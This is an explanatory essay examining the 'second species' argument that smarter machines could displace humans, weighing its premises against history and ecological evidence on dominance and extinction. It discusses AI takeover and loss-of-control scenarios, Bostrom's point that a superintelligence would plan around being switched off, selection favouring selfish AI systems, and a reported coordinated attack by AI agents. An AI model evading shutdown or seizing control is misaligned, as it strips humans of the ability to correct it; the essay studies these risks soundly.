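# The argument that advanced machines could displace humans as the dominant species

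## The argument and where it comes from

Humans control more of the Earth than any other species, and the usual explanation is that they are the most intelligent. One family of arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) starts from this explanation. If humans are dominant because of their intelligence, more intelligent machines could displace them, leaving humans in roughly the position that gorillas and chimpanzees are in today. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave the argument its current name, the "second species" argument, in 2020, but the English writer Samuel Butler had published most of it in 1863.

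Its defenders can state it in two sentences, which is a good part of its appeal, but the short forms skip steps. With the biology written in, the argument has six premises:

1. Humans hold first place among species because of their intelligence.
2. Competition for resources, and for energy above all, decides which species last.
3. Machines will surpass human intelligence, and they will need the same resources as humans.
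4. Those machines will act as rivals of humans.
5. The species that loses first place loses its life or its future.
6. This is therefore the central risk from advanced machines.

Premise 6 is really a conclusion, and the other five premises don't fully support it. They could all be true and still show only that the risk is serious. Calling it the central risk requires comparing it with other dangers, such as people using AI to make weapons. Premise 5 also joins two quite different outcomes with an "or". A species can die out, as the dodo did, or survive with little say in what happens to it, which is closer to the gorilla's position. Readers who find the argument too dramatic may want to check which outcome its author had in mind.

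### Superintelligence and loss of control

A superintelligence is a system that is better than humans at almost every cognitive task, though definitions differ on how much better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word common, reserved it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) likewise uses the phrase "much more intelligent than humans". Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, sets a lower bar. He said the word "means smarter than people" in an October 2026 *Guardian* interview, quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, while complaining that President Trump had started to use it for AI in general.

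The argument's comparison with gorillas depends a good deal on how much more capable than people the machines would be. If they were only somewhat more capable, a better comparison might be between a strong country and a weak one, and strong countries don't usually wipe out weak ones.

It is also unclear which abilities should count. Katja Grace and her co-authors point out that a calculator is better than every human at arithmetic but doesn't dominate anyone. Their *Second species argument for AI x-risk* is an entry in the research group AI Impacts' online list of arguments that AI is an existential risk (one that threatens humanity's survival or its long-run prospects). Ngo's wording excludes the calculator fairly well, because he counts only the abilities "by which we maintain and exert that control". He has in mind coordinating complex societies and deploying advanced technology, which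 calculators can't do.

Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or redirect the machines that shape their future. It can happen without deaths or conflict. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) describes two ways this could happen. Neither relies on comparing species, so someone who rejects every comparison with animals would still have to answer both arguments. Machines might become so much better at making decisions that people hand most decisions over to them. Grace and Young compare humanity in this case to a child king whose advisers are far more competent than he is. Or AI might speed events up until people have no time to make choices that matter. Grace and Young object to the first argument that people already own software far superior to them at particular jobs and have not lost power to it, and that users could make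 AI systems compete for their business, as they do with companies.

By Hinton's own account, machines have not yet passed his lower bar. On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, he spoke of beings that "may soon be smarter than us" (NDTV Profit, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, 2026). But AI systems now do things that until recently only skilled people did. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) mounted a coordinated attack on the machine-learning company Hugging Face in July. It also reports that Anthropic said in September that its Claude model had helped discover an enzyme system with properties similar to those of the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

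### Three arguments that share a name

Writers on the subject tend to conflate three arguments: one from analogy with other species, one from competition for resources, and one from natural selection among machines. These depend on different premises, so an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

Ngo makes the species analogy, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell did before him. Grace and Young give it in four steps: (1) humans dominate other animals mainly because they are better at thinking and coordinating; (2) another "species" with abilities superior to those of humans would therefore dominate humans in the same way; (3) AI will in effect be such a species; (4) therefore AI will dominate humans. "Dominate" has a fairly modest meaning here. On the AI Impacts wiki, Grace and her co-authors illustrate it with land, which humans usually get when other animals want it too.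 Their wiki version concludes that humans will lose control and "the future will lose most of its value". That conclusion also requires the claim that a future controlled by machines would be worth little, which the four-step version does not need.

This analogy relies on premise 1 (intelligence put humans first), the half of premise 3 in which machines surpass people, and some form of premise 5. It doesn't need premise 2, because although people and gorillas may clash over land, the reasoning would be the same for any clash of aims. It obviously lacks premise 4, since none of its four steps concerns what the machines would want. That is left to the words "in the same way", which apply only if machines will want things that conflict with what people want, as people have wanted things that conflict with the interests of gorillas. Ngo noticed this omission and made the machines' goals a separate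 premise.

Grace and Young also list objections to the analogy, most of them aimed at premise 1. Elephants are far more intelligent than beetles, but it isn't clear that elephants have dominated beetles in any sense. Humans may owe their position less to clever individuals than to culture, meaning the ability to communicate and to store what they learn. It isn't clear how reassuring the point about culture is, since computers also communicate and store information well.

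The argument from resources is ecological and doesn't need the analogy with gorillas. When two populations draw on the same finite supply and one is better at getting it, the other dwindles. This argument depends on premise 2 and on the half of premise 3 that the analogy ignores, that machines will need what people need. It doesn't need premise 1, because a weed can crowd out a crop without being clever, and intelligence would matter only so far as it helped machines secure energy. The machines wouldn't have to be hostile either, since they would be rivals simply by using resources that people then couldn't use. Sam Altman of OpenAI came close to this argument when he recommended that humans merge with machines, reasoning that two species that want the same thing will fight if only one can have it.

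The resource argument requires fewer assumptions about psychology but more factual support. Its defenders have to show that the supply is short, that both sides depend on it, and that they couldn't divide it through an arrangement such as ownership or trade. If they can, the grimmer half of premise 5 follows quite naturally, because organisms die without energy.

A third argument appeals to natural selection. Its best-known defender is Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he treats competition among machines and the organisations that use them as the most important kind, and he expects it to favour selfish systems. The argument requires AI systems that differ from one another, copies that resemble their originals, and some variants that spread faster than others. It does not require that intelligence made humans dominant,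 nor that any single machine be superintelligent; it may be enough that businesses and governments come to prefer machines to people for most work. The argument is attractive because it gives a reason for premise 4, which the species analogy has to assume. Grace and Young classify the general idea as "multi-agent dynamics", separate from the second species argument. Their worry about it is that nobody knows in which direction AI would push the many competitive situations that already exist.

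It is easy to slip from one of the three arguments to another. Someone might start with the gorillas, which makes premise 1 feel secure, then bring in the extinctions that ecologists know from competition for food, and reach a conclusion that neither the analogy nor the ecology supports on its own. It is also a mistake to treat the three as independent evidence, even if all of them seem plausible. Grace and Young warn in a footnote that the arguments on their list often lead to the same catastrophe through different concepts.

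### From Butler to Carlsmith

Butler's version, "Darwin among the Machines", appeared in June 1863 as a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler asked what would succeed humans as the dominant species and answered that people were building it themselves. He argued that machines, with humans as their breeders, were improving far faster than animals or plants, and that people would in time be to machines what the horse and the dog are to people. He thought people might live rather comfortably that way, since machines would have reason to look after them, but he closed with a call to destroy every machine immediately. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this. Still, his short letter contains both the selection argument and the species analogy, and he saw that humans could lose their dominance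 without dying out.

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, took the idea from Butler. In a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he argued that once machines began to think, they would soon surpass human abilities, partly because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, and cited Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose people destroyed their machines for fear of this. In a radio talk the same year, he compared the prospect to being surpassed by pigs or rats. He did not explain why machines would want control.

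The phrase "species dominance" comes from the computer scientist Hugo de Garis, who used it in *The Artilect War* (2005) for the question of whether humanity should build machines vastly more intelligent than itself. He expected two human camps to fight a war over that question, killing billions, before any machine had taken over. In December 2014, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could "spell the end of the human race". He argued that machines could redesign themselves at an ever faster rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

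In 2015, Bostrom gave a reason why humans would find it hard to regain dominance. People often respond to worries about advanced machines by saying that we can always switch them off. Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had not switched off humanity, since they certainly had reasons to. His answer, as quoted by AI Impacts, was that a human is "an intelligent adversary" who can "anticipate threats and plan around them", and that a superintelligent machine would be much better at this than people are.

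Russell gave the analogy a memorable form in *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and the gorillas' future now depends largely on what humans choose. He defined the gorilla problem as the question of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines of "substantially greater intelligence". Much of the book sets out a way of designing machines that would let humans keep both. Unlike gorillas, which had no say in how humans evolved, the designers of machines can shape what they build, at least for now.

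By the time Ngo named the argument a year later, it relied little on biology. He put "species" in quotation marks and wrote that humans are not fully analogous to AI systems, only the best available example of general intelligence. He also acknowledged that the short version of the argument "relies on several vague concepts and intuitions". In the version he defended, there is a "significant chance" that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, people will build superintelligent machines whose goals conflict with human goals, and that these machines will gain control of humanity's future.

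The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) reduced the argument further, to one premise, that advanced AI systems would be like a second species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and a conclusion, "That's scary." He called this "very far from airtight logic" but kept it as an intuition pump, a picture that prompts a judgement without proving it. He uses it when he has two sentences to explain AI risk. His assessment of the short version seems fair. Whether the six-premise version is stronger depends on the evidence for each premise.

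### Hinton's comparisons in 2026

In public debate, the argument now reaches most people through Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI. In a *Guardian* interview of 13 October 2026, he said that "we're creating alien beings" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*) and that there are only a couple of years to adapt. The remark also circulated as one about species. Fakti.bg's *Geoffrey Hinton* quotes him as saying that people are creating "beings of another species", while Infobae's Spanish-language *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) has beings "of a different type". Both are probably translators' versions of "alien". He also used that word in interviews with the Indian broadcaster NDTV (*You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*) and with Channel 4 (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI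 ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

The difference matters because two species on one planet share an ancestry and often a food supply, while an alien might share neither. The alien comparison therefore supports the worry about a stranger with greater powers, but it does not support premise 2 or the claim that machines will need the same resources as people.

Hinton's comparison on CNN in September 2026 is closer to the gorilla problem. Suppose that the gap in intelligence between a machine and people were like the gap between people and chickens. According to the Israeli news site Srugim, in *"אבי הבינה המלאכותית" מזהיר* ("The 'father of artificial intelligence' warns"), Hinton said that the question would then no longer be how to stop the machine if it wanted to be rid of people. It would be how to make sure beforehand that it never wanted to. So he treats the contest of abilities as lost in advance,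 and everything comes to hang on premise 4. (Chickens, for what it's worth, are nowhere near extinction. Few people would envy them.)

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has attacked Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades as "not grounded on science". The chicken comparison does not depend on this estimate, and Hinton himself grants that such figures are largely intuitive. He says he gives them to convey that the risk is serious.

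Hinton's proposal for avoiding this outcome draws on another comparison from biology. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports that, at a science festival in Tenerife on 20 October, he likened future AI and humanity to a mother and her child, where the more capable party protects the weaker one. He told NDTV that a lot of money should go into finding out whether people can create AIs "that will always like us more than they like themselves". If they can, premises 1 and 3 could be true and premise 4 false. But a mother's attachment to her child is a product of evolution, and researchers have no reliable method for giving a machine anything like it.

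## What "top predator" and "dominant species" mean

Premise 1 is that humans rank first among species. The most familiar ranking of species is the food chain. Humans are much closer to the bottom of it than the top on the measure that ecologists usually use, although many people would put them at the top.

### Where humans stand in the food chain

That measure is the trophic level, which reflects how many steps lie between an animal and the plants that its food ultimately comes from. Plants and other organisms that make their own food are at level 1. An animal's level is one more than the average level of what it eats, where each food counts in proportion to its quantity:

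trophic level = 1 + (Q₁ × TL₁ + Q₂ × TL₂ + …) / (Q₁ + Q₂ + …)

Q is the quantity of each food and TL is that food's own trophic level. A cow eats only plants, so it is at level 2. If a person's diet is 80% plants, 15% beef and 5% level-3 fish, the average level of the food is 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.25, which puts the person at 2.25. To reach level 4, the person would have to eat only animals that eat only herbivores.

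*Eating up the world's food web and the human trophic level* (Bonhommeau, Dubroca and colleagues, 2013) was the first paper to calculate a trophic level for humanity as a whole. It used United Nations figures on the food supply of 176 countries and found a global median of 2.21 for 2009, about the level of a pig or an anchovy. Polar bears and killer whales reach levels of up to 5.5. Iceland, where meat and fish made up half the diet, came to only 2.57, and Burundi, where people ate almost nothing but plants, came to 2.04. These figures include food that people threw away, but no plausible correction for waste would bring humans near the killer whale's level.

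Eating low in the food chain is part of what allows there to be so many humans, so a low position isn't a sign of weakness. Only about a tenth of the energy at one trophic level reaches the next (the share varies a lot between ecosystems), so it takes roughly 100 kg of plant matter to produce 1 kg of an animal at level 3. Eight billion people could not eat as high in the food chain as killer whales do.

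Whether humans count as top predators (also called apex predators) depends on the definition. *Reply to Roopnarine* (2014), by Anne-Elise Nieblas, Bonhommeau and colleagues, discusses two definitions. The more common one requires a place at the highest trophic levels, which humans don't have. The other requires only that an animal have no predators of its own, and humans more or less meet it. Peter Roopnarine had argued that humans are apex predators at sea because fisheries take so many fish from high in the food chain. Nieblas and colleagues agreed that a calculation based on the marine catch would give humans a much higher trophic level, but doubted that fishers who don't eat their whole catch are predators in the usual sense. In everyday speech, a top predator is an animal that eats other animals and that no other animal regularly hunts. It is reasonable to call humans top predators in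 that sense, as long as the term isn't taken to mean that they are like lions in other ways.

Humans may once have been apex predators, as lions are. *The evolution of the human trophic level during the Pleistocene* (2021), by Miki Ben-Dor, Raphael Sirtoli and Ran Barkai, reviews 25 sources of evidence from physiology, genetics, archaeology and other fields. It concludes that the human lineage became carnivorous, most strongly in *Homo erectus*, and then moved back down the food chain from the Upper Palaeolithic until the arrival of farming. Tel Aviv University's *Got Beef?* says humans were apex predators for about two million years. The evidence includes the high acidity of human stomachs, which is also found in carnivores. Such evidence is less direct than food statistics, and diets varied between places. *Isotopic evidence of high reliance on plant food* describes hunter-gatherers at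 Taforalt in Morocco who depended heavily on plants, though they lived in the Later Stone Age, when meat-eating was already in decline by Ben-Dor's account.

If Ben-Dor and his co-authors are right, human ancestors were highest in the food chain when they had stone tools and little influence on the planet, and humans took over most of the land after they had moved down. That would be evidence against equating the dominant species with the one at the top of the food chain.

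### Humans as killers of other animals

Another approach is to measure what people kill, whether or not they eat it. Darimont, Fox and colleagues (2015), in *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators*, collected 2,125 estimates of the share of a prey population that a predator kills in a year, and compared human hunters and fishers with other predators of land mammals and marine fish. Humans killed adult prey at median rates up to 14 times higher than other predators did, so the researchers called humans a "super predator". They stressed adults because a population depends on them to reproduce.

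The factor of 14 applies to fish. On land, according to Raincoast Conservation Foundation's *The human super predator revealed* (2015), hunters kill adult herbivores such as deer at about the same rate as other predators do, but kill large carnivores at nine times the rate.

Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, objected on the website Sustainable Fisheries UW that the study compares humans with one predator species at a time. Many predators take only a tiny share of any given fish species, which lowers the median. For the round sardinella, the data covered 15 predators with a median rate of 1%, although the top three rates were 71%, 44% and 40%. Hilborn's own analysis of 223 fish stocks found that fishing removed about half as many adults as natural causes (mostly predation) did. He seems right that the 14-fold figure can't show that humans take more fish than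 all other predators combined. His criticism does less to weaken the finding about large carnivores, which matters more here because lions and wolves have the best claim to be top predators.

Bonhommeau also objected that a predator eats what it kills and people often don't, according to Live Science's *Are humans at the top of the food chain?* He and his colleagues preferred the term "super-consumer". Later work by Darimont himself rather supports the point. *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences* (Darimont, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) counted every use that removes animals from the wild, including capture for the pet trade. By that count, people exploit 14,663 of 46,755 vertebrate species, up to 300 times as many as comparable predators do over the same range, but they eat only about 55% of the species they exploit. Humans are unusual less for preying on other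 animals than for how many uses they have for them.

Hunters also do not seem to fill the ecological role of the predators they replace. For *Human hunters are no substitute for vanishing apex predators* (2026), Geng, Mammides and colleagues set up camera traps at 400 sites in southwestern China. Sites with dholes (a wild dog), Asian golden cats or clouded leopards had 33% more species than sites with human hunters. There were only 21 hunter sites, and the predators may have settled where prey was most varied, although the researchers matched the sites for terrain, vegetation and distance from roads. All three animals are apex predators by Geng's definition, and such predators are now rare or gone in much of the region, so being at the top of a food chain did not give them much power over what happened to it.

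### Weight, movement and plant growth

Some writers instead base the case for human primacy on quantity. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues, gives the newest estimates of mammal biomass, the total weight of living mammals. In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Wild mammals on land and at sea have since fallen to about 60 million tonnes, while humans and domesticated mammals have reached about 1,100 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science, where Greenspoon works.

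*Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) puts human biomass at about 430 million tonnes. By these figures, humans make up about 37% of mammal biomass, domesticated mammals 58% and wild mammals 5%. The wild figure is the least certain. Santini and colleagues used local population densities to estimate 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, which *Reply to Santini et al* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) considers unreasonably high. But even if wild land mammals weighed three times the 20 million tonnes in Rosenberg's paper, wild mammals would still make up less than a tenth of the total.

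Rosenberg and colleagues also multiplied the weight of each group of animals by the distance it travels in a year. By this measure, human movement, including travel by car and aeroplane, is about 40 times that of all wild land mammals, birds and land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) combined.

Plant growth is more relevant to the argument from resources, because nearly all animals ultimately depend on it. Ecologists measure it as net primary production, the plant matter that grows in a year minus what plants burn to stay alive. In 2013, Bonhommeau and colleagues put the share taken by humans, one species among millions, at 25%, counting both food production and other uses of land. Much of that share feeds livestock.

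In *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, Dave Rollo, a policy specialist at an organisation that campaigns against economic growth, uses the biomass figures to call humans the "undisputed masters" of the planet, then turns to the second species argument. But domesticated mammals outweigh people, and that doesn't make cattle dominant. The weight of cattle is evidence of human power only because people decided how many cattle there would be. Biomass is at best a symptom of dominance, which still needs to be defined.

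### The objection that nature has no top

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Blake Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, rejects the ranking of species altogether. Richards is a computer scientist and neuroscientist at McGill University, and his co-authors also work on AI. They compare a hierarchy of species to the "Great Chain of Being", the old picture in which every creature has its rank. They argue that species form a web of mutual dependence with no "top" or "bottom". They add that biologists usually use "dominance" among animals to mean a relation between individuals of one species, as when one hen drives another away from the feed.

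The objection is fair as biology. Trophic levels rank species by what they eat, not by their importance, and lions depend on antelope at least as much as antelope depend on lions. The objection works well against anyone who imagines evolution as a contest for a top position that machines are about to win, because evolution has no such position.

The second species argument needs only a minimal notion of dominance: the power of one group to get its way when its aims conflict with those of others. Grace and Young's example of land fits this definition. A group can have this power over others it depends on, just as an employer can usually overrule the staff it depends on. Dependence does limit how far the stronger side can safely go, so Richards and colleagues have a point about how that side would use its power, even if they don't show that it lacks that power.

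### Hard cases

Bacteria are the obvious challenge to human dominance. Together with similar single-celled organisms, they weigh about 200 billion tonnes, by the estimate that Rosenberg and colleagues use, which is more than 400 times as much as humanity. They have no aims in the ordinary sense, so "aims" here loosely means whatever would help them spread. People get their way when they chlorinate a water supply, but not when a resistant strain kills a patient. People couldn't rid the Earth of bacteria, and they would die if they did. Human dominance over bacteria is therefore patchy, and a definition that made it complete would be a bad one. But bacteria cannot form plans, let alone carry out a plan for the next century against human opposition.

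How far humans dominate ants depends on what the conflict is about. A builder who wants a plot of land can take it regardless of the ant colonies there, and may never notice them. Eradicating a whole species is much harder. The United States has been fighting the imported fire ant since the 1950s and still has it. Ants survive human dominance because they are small, numerous and quick to breed, which makes them easy to ignore and expensive to eradicate. Humans are large and breed slowly, so they would have less of this protection if machines came to dominate them.

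A population can flourish in numbers while another group controls its future. Wheat was once a wild grass of the Middle East and now grows on most continents, so someone who measures success by the number of copies could argue that humans serve wheat. Under the working definition, humans are dominant because farmers decide where wheat grows, which varieties to keep and when to cut it, and wheat could not stop people from switching to another grain.

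Dominance in this argument means what a species can do as a group over years. Crocodiles, lions and tigers still kill people in some places, and an unarmed villager who meets a tiger does not dominate it in any sense. But people as a group can clear the forest, shoot the animal or set up a reserve for it, and Live Science names habitat loss and clashes with people as the main causes of the decline in lions. Villagers may not benefit much from this power, because officials in a distant capital often decide whether they may shoot.

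It is unclear how much control humans have to lose. Nobody decides for humanity as a whole, and some of the largest human effects on the planet, such as the warming of the climate, were unintended, so they show influence rather than control. Still, people can notice that the climate is warming, argue about it and change course. According to the argument, advanced machines could put that ability at risk.

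Machines could take control without changing humans' place in the food chain. Machines don't eat, so they have no trophic level, and humans could stay at 2.21. People might weigh as much as they do now, keep as many cattle and hunt the same deer. Gorillas still eat leaves and fruit, as they did before there were humans, but humans now decide whether their forest stays.

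## Whether intelligence decides which species survive

Premise 1 is that humans became the dominant species because of their intelligence. Defenders of the argument often rely on a broader law, that the more intelligent of two species tends to win. The argument strictly requires only the claim about humans and some reason to think that machines would repeat the pattern. But the law is much easier to test, because it can be checked against thousands of other species.

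### What humans did to large animals

The best evidence for premise 1 is that many other large animals died out as people spread around the world. Australia once had a relative of the wombat that weighed about a tonne, and South America had ground sloths of more than four tonnes. According to a review of the evidence, *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, only 11 of the 57 species of plant-eaters that weighed a tonne or more survive. Most of the losses came within the last 50,000 years, in every kind of environment from the Arctic to the tropics. No other wave of extinctions in the past 66 million years hit large species so selectively.

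Researchers have argued for more than 200 years about whether people or the climate caused this. The review finds little support for a major influence of climate and strong support for human pressure, with some newer evidence that the losses began under earlier relatives of modern humans. *Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion* (2023) also attributes the losses overwhelmingly to *Homo sapiens*. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* examines the large animals that survived. Variation in an animal's genome reflects how large its ancestral population was at different times, so the researchers could reconstruct the history of 139 living species, 91% of which had declined. The declines became widespread on all landmasses between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, which fits the spread of humans better than it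 fits changes in climate. The researchers estimate that the total weight of large animals fell by more than 90% over the past 50,000 years.

All three studies come largely from one research centre, at Aarhus University in Denmark, so they are not independent evidence. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* is more cautious about the causes, which it describes as extensively debated. It notes that few extinctions have been directly dated and reports evidence that environmental change made species more vulnerable. Human pressure was probably the main cause, with climate contributing more in some places than the Aarhus group allows.

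Evidence that humans drove large mammals extinct doesn't yet show that intelligence was the reason. Large mammals breed slowly, so hunters can wipe out a species by killing slightly more animals each year than are born, which doesn't require great intelligence. The range of places where humans lived does seem to reflect intelligence. They lived among mammoths in Siberia and giant marsupials in Australia, with clothing, weapons and methods suited to each place, and no other large predator has done anything similar.

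Defenders of the argument often cite the rhinoceros to show that one species can endanger another without hostility. Between 1970 and the mid-1990s, poachers killed about 96% of Africa's black rhinos, mainly for their horns, which buyers wanted for traditional medicine and dagger handles. The killing was deliberate, but the near-extinction was a side effect, and poachers who lived off horn had reason to want more rhinos. Rhinos are far stronger than people, but they can't make rifles or understand the horn trade. The southern white rhino, by contrast, recovered from fewer than a hundred animals around 1900 to many thousands because some people decided to guard it. Human abilities were much the same in both cases, so the outcomes differed because of what people wanted.

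### Extinctions without intelligence

Richards and colleagues reject both the idea that species have a ranking and the claim that intelligence decides which ones survive. They say that one species can drive another extinct in three ways, none of which requires a brain: by competing with it for resources, by hunting or consuming too many of its members, or by changing the climate or habitat it depends on. Their main example is the Late Devonian extinction, which killed about three-quarters of all species roughly 370 million years ago. They attribute it partly to the spread of land plants.

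The usual explanation is that plants had developed deep roots, which broke up rock and released nutrients such as phosphorus. Rivers carried the nutrients to the sea, where they fed huge blooms of algae, and the water lost its oxygen as the algae rotted. Plants also removed carbon dioxide from the air, which would have cooled the climate. Geologists take this explanation seriously but haven't settled on it. Volcanic eruptions are a leading rival, and the losses came in several pulses over millions of years, so the pulses may not share a cause. Richards and his co-authors write only that plants are "believed to have been a cause", which seems about right.

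Even if plants were to blame, they are an odd example, because land plants were not one species and many of their victims were reef builders and shellfish with little or no brain. The chytrid fungus is a better example because it has no brain, while the frogs and other amphibians whose skin it infects do. In about half a century, it has contributed to the decline of some 500 amphibian species, of which around 90 are probably extinct. People unintentionally helped the fungus spread by shipping amphibians around the world. So the general law has exceptions, some of them recent.

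The example of elephants and beetles in Grace and Young's list of objections (moths in the AI Impacts wiki's version) is a weaker exception. Elephants and moths rarely want the same thing, so they have little to compete over. When they do conflict, as when an elephant pulls down a tree full of caterpillars, the elephant wins because it is so much larger.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry use rabies as an example in a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI", their term for AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they want to show that an organism can harm or manipulate another without being more intelligent. The rabies virus has five genes and no nervous system, yet it travels to the brain of a dog or other mammal and often makes the animal aggressive. It also builds up in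 the animal's saliva, so bites pass it on. The researchers worry that an AI system might likewise become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence, so waiting for superintelligence would mean acting too late.

But rabies doesn't dominate humans in the sense relevant to the second species argument. People have had a vaccine since 1885, and many countries have eliminated the disease in dogs. It still kills tens of thousands of people a year, mostly in Asia and Africa, largely because vaccination doesn't reach enough dogs and people there. The virus can't anticipate a vaccination campaign or plan around it. A fungus or a virus can kill without any intelligence, but intelligence seems to help a great deal if you want to keep winning against an opponent who is trying to stop you.

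### Brain size and survival in other animals

Zoologists have used brain size as a rough measure of intelligence to test whether intelligence helps species survive. They usually correct for body size, since large animals have large brains whether or not they are clever. Most of this work is based on the idea that a larger brain lets an animal change its behaviour when it meets something unfamiliar, such as a new food or predator.

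Animals that people have moved to new places provide a kind of natural experiment. Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, collected records of about 440 releases of mammals outside their native range, covering 66 species. About three-quarters of the releases led to a lasting population. Species with large brains for their size succeeded more often, even after the researchers accounted for the number of animals released, how many habitats the species could use, how fast it bred and several other factors. Absolute brain size made no difference. The number of animals released was statistically the clearest influence on success.

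The same pattern had already appeared in birds, across 645 introductions of 195 species, but it did not appear in fish. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* describes a study of 39 introduced fish species whose success depended on fecundity and parental care, not brain size.

Other studies of birds also mostly link large brains to survival. *Behavioral flexibility*, a review, reports that birds with larger brains for their size have lower adult mortality. Such birds are also unusually common in cold, seasonal places where conditions are hard to predict. But grouse, which have small brains, live in those places all year round (*Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*), so a large brain is only one way of coping.

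Large brains also seem to have helped mammals survive the extinctions that accompanied the spread of humans. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living species with 50 extinct ones. In a simple comparison, the survivors had brains 83% larger than extinct species of similar body size. The difference falls to 53% after adjusting for the order to which each species belongs (carnivores, primates and so on), and to 14% after fully correcting for shared ancestry. The 14% figure is probably the most reliable, because close relatives tend to have similar brains and similar chances of survival. Body size alone, however, accounted for 81% of the variation in which species died out, and adding brain size to the model raised this only to 84%.

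Geography also complicates the link between brain size and extinction. The extinct animals with the smallest brains, such as the giant sloths and the giant wombat relative, lived mainly in South America and Australia. Animals there had never met human hunters, and Dembitzer and colleagues would expect them to suffer more for that reason too.

The University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes a study by Eric Abelson of 224 carnivore species that lived between 40 million and 12,000 years ago. For most of them, a doubling of brain size was associated with considerably lower odds of extinction at any given time. For the largest tenth of species, it made little difference.

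Among mammals alive today, by contrast, larger brains go with a higher risk of extinction. In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) studied 474 species, using their status on the international Red List as the measure of risk. To find out whether brain size affects risk directly or through something else, they tested 36 causal models against the data. In the best models, a larger brain goes with longer pregnancy and later weaning, which in turn go with a higher risk of extinction. Brain size had no direct effect in the sample as a whole, but in primates it also increased the risk directly.

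The main reason is that brain tissue uses a lot of energy (the human brain is about 2% of body weight but uses nearly 20% of the body's energy), and large-brained young take a long time to grow. A species that breeds slowly can't easily replace the animals that hunters take. Among the 228 species in the sample that people hunt or otherwise exploit, slow reproduction again went with higher risk. No such link appeared among the 40 species that suffer from habitat loss but not exploitation, though a link could easily go undetected in so small a group.

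Two other studies of living mammals had similar results. Abelson compared several hundred species and found that those with larger relative brains were more likely to be endangered, especially if they were small (Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*). In *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria*, Asanbe (2026) found that, across 314 species, brain mass was the most consistent predictor of risk from different threats. However, Asanbe counted a species as exposed to any threat mentioned in its Red List profile, and large, well-studied animals may simply have fuller profiles. Dembitzer and colleagues say that large brains are associated with lower risk in living mammals too, but their data compare surviving species with extinct ones, so the Gonzalez-Voyer study provides better evidence on this point.

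Abelson thinks that a large brain helped species survive while extinctions were rare, but that human pressure now overwhelms this advantage. Flexible behavior cannot save an animal whose forest is gone. If he is right, intelligence protects species only weakly in ordinary times and fails to protect them when a much more powerful species arrives. This weakens the hope that human intelligence would protect people from superior machines.

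Machines would also avoid the main disadvantage of a large brain, which endangers a mammal by slowing its reproduction. A company can make as many copies of a trained AI system as its computers can run. Living mammals therefore provide evidence against the general law for animals, but little evidence about machines.

### Culture as the source of human power

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers the best-known rival explanation of human success. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people do well because each generation learns from the one before and adds a little, until a group knows far more than any member could have worked out alone. He calls such a group a "collective brain" and argues that larger and better-connected groups invent more and lose less of what they know. In his view, people relying only on their own intelligence are not especially good at surviving.

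Some of Henrich's evidence comes from explorers who got into trouble. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The two men copied the Yandruwandha in eating nardoo, a fern, but apparently didn't prepare it in the way that makes it safe, and they died within weeks. They had the same brains as the Yandruwandha but lacked their knowledge. Henrich also cites tests in which children of about two and a half did no better than chimpanzees at most problems involving space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning from someone else's demonstration.

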